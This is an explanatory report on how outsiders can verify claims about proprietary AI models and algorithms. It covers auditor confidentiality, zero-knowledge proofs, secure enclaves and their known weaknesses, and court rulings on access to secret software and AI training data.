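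METR disclosed both incidents voluntarily, so its record may look worse than that of an auditor that keeps its incidents private. Developers lose secrets too, and Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research from at least two leading AI companies. But giving an auditor a copy of a secret adds to the existing risk of a leak from the developer. Both of METR's incidents began with ordinary mistakes that a written policy had not prevented.

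Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises is safest. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to insist on this and to restrict copying and note-taking. However, an auditor without notes may struggle to defend its findings if the developer disputes them, and a second auditor could not easily retrace its work. A compromise would be to keep the auditor's notes on the premises in a sealed file that the supervisory body could open but the developer could not alter.

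### Unearned credibility

Some critics worry less about leaks than about the authority an audit gives a company's claims. Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers invoke AI evaluations as though they were standards, which emerge from expertise, deliberation and consensus. An evaluation may reflect only the choices of the few people who designed it.

Financial auditors call a related problem the "expectations gap". Many people think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The gap could be wider in AI. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, an auditor queries a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company could accurately advertise that system as "independently audited", and few customers would ask what level of assurance the audit provided.

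A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads customers to take fewer precautions or legislators to drop plans for something stricter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge part of this danger, warning that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

Printing the assurance level beside every verdict would help expert readers, such as insurers and large customers. Ordinary users would probably overlook it, much as participants in the disclosure experiments were too trusting when they heard nothing. An expiry date might be easier to understand. Brundage and colleagues propose that each verdict name the version and settings it covers, and lapse when the developer makes a material change. But developers alter their systems constantly, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should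 bring the auditor back.

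## Can a claim be proved without revealing the secret behind it?

Cryptography and specialised chips sometimes let a developer prove a claim to people who never see the evidence, which can reduce how much the developer and the public have to trust an auditor.

Suppose a developer claims that its secret model scores 90% on an auditor's secret test. The auditor won't hand over the questions and the developer won't hand over the weights, but they could settle the claim in four steps:

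1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes which weights it is talking about without revealing them.
2. The test runs somewhere that neither side can see the other's material.
3. A mathematical proof, or a statement signed by the hardware, ties the score to the committed weights.
4. Users check that the service they pay for runs the same weights.

### Committing to the weights

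A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, like a sealed envelope. The developer can make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be binding, so that the developer cannot later claim it meant a different model, and hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the contents. To hide the contents, the developer mixes a secret random number into the model file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the model was a copy of a public one could hash the public model and compare the hashes.

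The developer has to commit to a model before it sees the test questions. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer that knows the test in advance can produce a model that scores over 99% on it and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. A cryptographic proof of the 99% score would still be valid. They found six of nine published schemes for certifying models at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating. They recommend fresh questions for every audit, because an auditor cannot safely reuse a test once the developer has learned much of it.

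### A proof that reveals nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Suppose you are colour-blind and hold a red ball and a green ball that look identical to you. A friend says that they are different colours. You put them behind your back, swap them or don't, bring them out again and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, your friend could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers you are convinced that the balls differ, though you still don't know which one is red.

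The developer's statement is that the committed weights score 90% on the auditor's questions. In modern proofs, the developer produces a single file instead of going through the repeated questioning, and anyone can check that file later.

To make that file, the developer must first express the model's calculations as equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a large grid of whole numbers that must follow certain rules. A rule can require two cells to be equal, a group of cells to match an entry in a fixed table, or some cells to satisfy an equation.

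Take a single artificial neuron with inputs 4 and 5 and secret weights 3 and −2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives *s* = 12 − 10 = 2. Its output, *y*, is whichever is larger, *s* or zero, so *y* is also 2. Three rules are enough to check this:

- *s* = 3 × 4 + (−2) × 5
- *y* × (*y* − *s*) = 0, which means that *y* is either zero or *s*
- *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ *s*, which means that *y* is the larger of the two

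If the developer falsely wrote *y* = 7, the product in the middle rule would be 35 instead of zero. If it wrote *y* = 0, that product would be zero, but *y* would be smaller than *s*.

A language model's calculations produce billions of such rules, too many to check one at a time, so the proof combines them into polynomials. The simplest polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. If you compare them at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that they agree is at most one in a million. More complicated polynomials can agree at more points, but the checker's point is chosen from so many numbers that a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The developer must commit to its numbers before it learns which point the checker will use, so it cannot adjust them to fit.

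The grid holds only whole numbers, but a model's weights are usually fractions, so the developer scales and rounds them, and the proof is about the rounded copy. The loss in accuracy can be small. It was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained image classifiers with rounded arithmetic. But proving that the rounded copy scores 90% does not strictly prove that the original does.

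### How long does a proof take?

Proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *DiFR* (2025) reports times for two earlier systems, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time for one of them, zkLLM, on a smaller model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest times. The researchers used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the comparison is rough.

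| System | Model | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per run of the model |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per run of the model |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | A model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

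Liang and colleagues' design is close to the worked example. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. The measure can be the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, which is similar to a score on a multiple-choice test. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions of up to 512 tokens each. At 131 seconds per question, a developer with a 13-billion-weight model would need about 36 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or about an hour on 36 GPUs. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour, but the developer only has to do that once. The developer also has to commit to the model's intermediate values for each question, and the 131 seconds do not include the time for that.

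Liang and colleagues estimated these times by running the main operations separately on made-up numbers and adding up how long each took. They did not time a complete proof about a real model answering real questions. The largest model in their study is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Long answers are harder to prove. *DiFR* cites an estimate, extrapolated from zkLLM's speed, that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. Once an answer exists, a developer could in principle prove all its tokens in one longer run of the model.

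Some researchers have found faster methods. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work on the layers at once, though its measurements come from small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, in which the developer commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the evidence includes the weights on that path, so each check reveals a little of the developer's secret.

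Liang and colleagues' method also hides the developer's weights from the auditor but not the auditor's questions from the developer, who sees them as soon as the test begins. An auditor that wants to reuse its questions therefore needs another way to run the test. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which many developers want to hide.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The developer sends in its weights and the auditor sends in its questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

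Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data.

Before either side sends anything, it needs to know which program the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip hashes it, then signs the hashes in a statement called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those of the program it agreed to, and uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each side also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

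The program may contain secrets, such as the developer's code for running the model or the auditor's grading method. Neither side wants to load the other's hidden code, which might copy its material and send it out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as addition and multiplication, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor can then be confident that the developer's hidden code will not leak the auditor's questions, even without seeing what the code calculates.

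To connect the score to the commitment, the attestation has to identify the model as well as the program. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the enclave hashes the weights, the test questions and the grading code, and the chip signs a statement that links these hashes to the score. The statement then goes into a public log. The enclave releases only the overall result, because the model's full answers could reveal some of the questions or help someone copy the model.

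### Three trials

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds. The two sides spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Instead of real secrets, they used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not show that two organisations would trust an enclave with their real secrets.

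Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks. They ran it in an Amazon enclave without a GPU and had to compress it to fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and using the enclave roughly doubled it again. Newer enclaves can include a GPU.

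In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. One evaluator, AVERI, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. Another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about harmful content. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

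The Gemini trial is the closest anyone has come to the worked example with real secrets on both sides, but Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Google could not easily rewrite all of its software using only approved functions, so AVERI agreed to let some code run uninspected. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its public source code. Google also supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation. The trial shows that a large company and an outside evaluator can agree to use an enclave, but it is weaker evidence that Google could not have read the questions.

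Trask and colleagues did not publish the model's scores. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves after decrypting them, so the attestation could not cover the grades. In the worked example, the auditor could avoid this by using questions with fixed answers and having a program in the enclave grade the responses.

### What do you have to trust?

An auditor that uses an enclave has to trust the chip maker. If the maker mishandled its signing keys, someone could forge an attestation from a chip that did not exist. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this would make the secrets less safe, because a thief would have to break only one of the chips.

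*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) says that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, "not that the code is correct". If the grading program counts some wrong answers as right, the chip will sign the wrong score. Researchers have also found a series of security flaws in the enclave technology of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and an auditor can refuse to use a chip with out-of-date software.

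Physical tampering is harder to fix. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can extract the keys behind Intel's attestations and use them to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation and extracted secret keys from an AMD enclave. Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to resist such attacks. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires hardware changes, though machines in well-guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to install a device inside them.

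Data centre guards keep out strangers, but they don't protect an enclave from the company that employs them. An enclave in the developer's own data centre therefore gives the auditor much less protection, because the developer has both access and a motive to interfere. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host, but in the Gemini trial Google was both the developer and the host. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check where a chip is, or to accept only chips they know are in secure places.

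A zero-knowledge proof can be trusted regardless of who owns the machine that made it, provided that the proof software has no serious bugs and the underlying cryptography is sound. Under those conditions, a false proof fails wherever the developer made it. Enclaves also depend on cryptography, and nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the weaknesses announced in December 2026, whose details are undisclosed, affect either method.

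### Is the service using the tested model?

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the service also runs in an enclave, so that the developer cannot swap models after the test. The enclave hashes the weights when it loads them and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the public log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and the model's test score. The user's software can check the signature automatically, much as a web browser checks that a connection is secure. Unlike statistical tests of a model's identity, this works even if only the developer has a copy of the model.

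A developer can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights by rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that deals with this by publishing which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt it has approved. Users can check that the enclave is running those versions.

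Making a zero-knowledge proof for every answer would be far too slow, but users could request proofs for a few answers chosen at random. Suppose a dishonest provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. If users choose 50 answers at random after receiving them, they have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that the provider cannot prove. For a 13-billion-weight model and short answers, making the 50 proofs would take just under two hours at Liang and colleagues' speed. However, the provider might blame a mismatch on rounding unless it served its customers with the same rounded copy of the model that it used for the proofs.

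### Proofs about training data

A developer may also want to prove a claim about how it built the model, such as that the training data contained no pirated books. It has to prove that the committed data produced the committed weights, because it could otherwise commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets the developer of a small model prove claims about it without revealing the data or the model. The developer commits to every item in the dataset and uses public random numbers to set the order of training, so that it cannot pick a favorable order. It then proves that it carried out each training step correctly. Afterwards, anyone can propose a question about the data or the model, and if the developer agrees to answer, it provides a proof that the answer is correct.

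In one experiment, researchers proved that none of about 1,000 flower photographs in a training set resembled a copyright holder's image. The proof cost $108, or about ten cents per photograph. At that price, checking a billion items would cost about $100 million.

Proofs of training become impractical for large models because training repeats its calculations so many times. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years, and the leading language models are many thousands of times larger. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* treats practical proofs of how developers made their models as a longer-term goal. Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by testing only the finished model, so their proofs don't show which data it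 was trained on.

An enclave could do this with much less computation. It would hash the data, run the training program and sign a statement about both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that training in an enclave with eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower than training without one. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts, because an enclave cannot produce such a statement for a model that already exists.

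Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not detect deliberately corrupted data. The check for copyrighted material depends on how the program measures similarity, and a developer could evade a crude measure by rewording the books. If the developer started from a model that someone else had trained, a proof about the developer's own training does not cover the data used to train the original model.

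### Which method is usable now?

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes of computing for each short text, even for a fairly small model | A test runs about 1% to 3% slower on recent GPUs if engineers configure them well |
| What you have to trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip maker, the software in the enclave, the cryptography and whoever can touch the machine |
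| What it proves | The committed weights produced this score on these questions | A genuine chip reported this score for these weights and questions |
| Are the weights hidden from the auditor? | Yes, but usually not the architecture | Yes |
| Are the questions hidden from the developer? | No, in Liang and colleagues' design | Yes |
| Largest language model measured | 13 billion weights, with estimated times | 397 billion weights, in a test of speed |

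*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything (2025)* recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can check again later. It recommends enclaves instead if the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

Of the two methods, only enclaves are close to practical for the most capable models. The speeds in the table come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in the enclave business. They did not test whether the enclaves were secure, and they found that badly configured software ran 30% to 40% slower. They used a single machine with eight GPUs, while the largest models need several machines. Trask and colleagues describe linking many enclaves as the next step. A risk raised in the 2024 trial is that the timing of messages between GPUs might then reveal something about the model.

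Computing speed may no longer be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now take more effort, so standard contracts and software could help more than faster chips. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

Developers could immediately start publishing commitments in the form of hashes of their models' weights. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would hash a model with a trillion weights in just over half an hour. The hash would reveal nothing useful to competitors, and an auditor or court could later use it to check which version a developer had tested. Commitments designed for zero-knowledge proofs take longer. At Liang and colleagues' speed, committing to a trillion weights would take about a day and a half on one GPU.

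### What neither method can prove

A perfect proof of a 90% score does not show that the test measures anything important. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a general guarantee of a model's safety. The model might do well on the auditor's questions but badly on the problems users bring to it. Even if the auditor chose 1,000 questions at random from the right subject, chance could move the score by about two percentage points in either direction.

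Neither method can show whether people supplied honest or accurate data. If the auditor's answer key is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%, and the proof of that score will be valid. A proof about a dataset with false labels can also be valid. A commitment shows that the data hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the data was accurate.

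A proof about one model also cannot show that the developer has no others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking a developer's declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. To rule out a secret model, an inspector would have to account for the use of every known data centre and establish that there were no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices in and around AI chips, but expect that developers could get round them until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but whether they would expose a secret model depends on how many people know about it and whether any of them will talk.

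## When do courts let people examine a proprietary system?

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to material that a company would not show them voluntarily. Before an American trial, each side can usually demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. If a company objects that the evidence is a trade secret, a judge decides whether the other side may see it.

The main rulings on secret software concern a prison sentence, teachers' jobs, a murder charge and a phone contract. In each case, someone with a lot at stake wanted to test a claim about a system, but its maker would not let them examine it.

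### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 on three scales. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three. The judge cited these ratings among the reasons for refusing probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

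Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his scores, and that using them violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including his scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him. The court reasoned that he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

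Checking the answers entered into COMPAS tests only the program's inputs. If a programming error made COMPAS count each arrest twice, the score could be wrong even though all 21 answers were right.

The secrecy hampered the court as well. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men and women with other women. Nobody in the courtroom could settle the question, yet the court concluded that the program's use of gender made it more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She said the court had made a mistake by refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe, because the court "needed all the help it could get".

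The court did not order Northpointe to disclose anything, but it required a written warning with every COMPAS report. The warning must state that the developer withholds its method, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads it has reason to be cautious but still cannot tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor, equivant, presents the ruling as approval of COMPAS, though it quotes the court's condition that judges observe these limits.

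### Teacher ratings that nobody could reproduce

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers by how much their students' test scores had improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with its program EVAAS and kept the code secret, even from the district. The program divided each teacher's raw score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

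The district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers would not be able to reproduce them. The union's expert had tried and failed to do so, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

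Even if a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. Recalculating one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Small errors could matter, since a score of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category and −1.99 did not.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. By the same reasoning, Houston's teachers were entitled to test the evidence against them.

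However, the judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. The court held that if a public agency cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The teachers won only part of their case. The court rejected their argument that the ratings were an irrational way to judge teaching, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It found that teachers could not check the scores, but it did not find that the scores were wrong.

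Loomis, who faced prison, got less protection than the teachers, who faced losing their jobs. The courts gave different weight to the score's role. The Wisconsin judge said the score had not changed the sentence, while Houston had made it a reason for dismissal. The Houston remedy is also narrow, because constitutional due process binds governments and not private companies. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software would need a different legal claim.

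### DNA software and a murder charge

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along the routes they had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. Other samples did not meet the standard for that analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns.

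TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The calculation has to allow for contamination and for DNA that the laboratory test failed to detect. A programming error in any of these steps could change the ratio. Such an error is hard to notice from the result alone, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, in the way that a breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood test.

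Before a hearing on whether TrueAllele was reliable enough to use as evidence, Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert, objected that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them. He also said the code was about 170,000 lines long and would take someone eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

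Both sides agreed that an inspection was possible but disagreed about its terms:

| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer | Pickett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Where | On a stand-alone computer, with a company representative watching and a camera recording | On a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Notes, screenshots and short extracts of code for the expert's report |
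| Who may not take part | Anyone who develops competing software or has a commercial, research or job interest in it | Anyone who develops competing software or has a commercial or job interest in it |
| Penalty for a breach | $1 million automatically | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes, but it still required them to be handwritten and still insisted on the automatic liability. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, said he needed to run the code as well as read it, and doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The trial judge refused Pickett's request.

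In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that when prosecutors rely on new DNA software of this kind, a defendant who shows a specific need can have the source code and the records of the software's development and testing. In judging that need, a court considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

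The court safeguarded the company's interests with a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. Anyone who breaks such an order can be punished for contempt of court, and a lawyer may also lose their licence. The court saw no need for an automatic $1 million penalty, since a model order that California's federal courts use in large patent cases has none. It left the details to the trial judge, so the ruling gave Pickett a right to examine the code but did not itself disclose any.

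Earlier reviews suggested that examining a system's code might be worthwhile. In 2008 New Jersey's highest court made the manufacturer of a breathalyser disclose the device's code. Reviewers found significant errors, though the court still accepted the device with changes. New York City's medical examiner used a program called FST in thousands of prosecutions before an expert found that it did not work as its developers had described.

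The court also cited errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. STRmix (2021) replied that several outside briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. That reply is a reason for caution about the STRmix example, but not about the reviews of the other two programs.

### Should criminal courts recognise a trade secret privilege?

By the time of the *Pickett* ruling, eighteen courts had refused to let defendants have TrueAllele's code independently examined. Some courts have recognised a trade secret privilege, which lets the owner of a secret withhold it even when it is relevant to the case. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* notes that courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have denied requests for forensic software code on this ground. It warns that secrecy can hide an inferior product and leave police relying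 on advertising.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. She finds that it lacks the historical basis most courts assume it has, and argues that it harms defendants and that owners of secrets do not need it. Trade secret law protects a company against people who take or use its secrets improperly, but the privilege also shuts out a defence expert who only wants to test the evidence, so Wexler concludes that it protects companies more than trade secret law does. In *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (2017), Samuelson adds that judges created the privilege in most states, so they can correct the mistake without waiting for a legislature.

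*The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (Katyal, 2019) looks at government more widely. Copyright and patent law both encourage disclosure, but software companies can combine them with trade secrecy and disclose very little. Katyal argues that this secrecy harms other innovators as well as the people the software is used to judge. She proposes "controlled disclosure" through reforms to intellectual property, contracts and discovery, but does not call for a complete overhaul of intellectual property.

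Vendors and the courts that sided with them reply that testing a program can show whether it works without anyone reading the code. A Pennsylvania court accepted this argument about TrueAllele in 2012, and later courts followed it. Scientists can mix DNA from known people, run the program and count how often it points to someone whose DNA is not in the mixture. A jury may learn more from that error rate than from an expert's opinion of the code. New Jersey's attorney general added that the law requires forensic methods to be generally accepted by scientists, not infallible.

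This reply is much stronger if the tests are independent and cover the version used in the case. Perlin had co-written both studies available to the Pennsylvania court. Upturn, an organisation that studies technology and justice, told the New Jersey court that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Tests can also miss an error that affects only unusual samples, and someone reading the code might notice it.

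Vendors also fear that protective orders will protect their code less well as the number of cases grows, because after fifty trials, fifty defence experts could have seen it. A judge could reduce this risk by appointing one expert to report to several courts, though each defendant would then have less control over what the expert asked.

Abolishing the privilege would still leave some methods secret. *Law Enforcement Privilege* describes a separate rule that lets police and prosecutors use the results of secret investigative methods without telling the defence how those methods work.

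### An explanation without the algorithm

European data protection law lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by computer. Neither Loomis nor the Houston teachers had this right. An Austrian case tested how far this right extends when the logic is a trade secret.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told CK. The information it had given her was suspicious, because it showed that she had very good credit.

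A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the expert would also have given her a list of scores that the same method produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European judges decided that CK was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but the company did not have to disclose the full algorithm. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, if she learned that her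 score would have been acceptable at another address, she would know what to dispute.

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the judges ruled that no country may decide the outcome in advance.

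The judgment did not give CK any new information, since it left the Vienna court to apply the law. But it dealt with the problem that a company's explanation may be false. CK probably could not detect a false explanation herself, whereas an authority or court that had the algorithm could compare it with what the company had told her. This check depends on officials having the time and expertise to do it. CK may also have to accept their conclusion without seeing the evidence, much as the public does with a confidential audit.

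### Searching AI companies' training data

Authors and publishers who sue AI developers for copyright infringement want to know whether a model's training data included their work. They have a good chance of finding out, because courts have long handled secrets in disputes between businesses. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay comparing criminal trials with patent suits, finds that judges in patent suits have generally limited companies' claims of privilege. It argues that criminal defendants should have a stronger right to evidence than parties to patent suits.

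In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. The lawyers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes, but could not copy any of the data or bring phones or cameras into the room. The terms resemble Cybergenetics' offer to Pickett, but searching text for a book's title is far easier than finding an unknown error in 170,000 lines of code.

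The *New York Times* and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines (computers simulated by software) that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased some of their results. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, and the newspapers said they had to repeat a lot of work as a result. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machines that the newspapers had requested. An auditor that has to work on the developer's computers risks losing work in the same way, whoever is at fault.

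The newspapers also wanted records of what ChatGPT tells its users. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. This let the newspapers choose their own searches instead of trusting OpenAI's. The protective order limited what they could do with the conversations.

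These cases undermine the argument that training data is too valuable for any outsider to see. A developer's opponents in court can search the data without taking a copy, and an auditor could do the same under similar terms. But the newspapers could afford to pay lawyers and experts for weeks of searching, and most people who doubt a developer's claims cannot.

### What stays behind the protective order

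In the copyright suits, as in *Pickett*, judges gave a few people access and threatened to punish them if they told anyone else what they saw. This protects the company's secrets and lets both sides argue about the same evidence. But the public usually learns only what appears in open court or in a published ruling, which may be very little if the parties settle first.

Judges can also make information from a case public. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to keep parts of a copyright case secret, finding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information competitors could use. The public then learned that Meta's staff had discussed training on LibGen, a large collection of pirated books. In June, Judge William Alsup's ruling in another case revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Neither disclosure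 would have helped a competitor build a better model.

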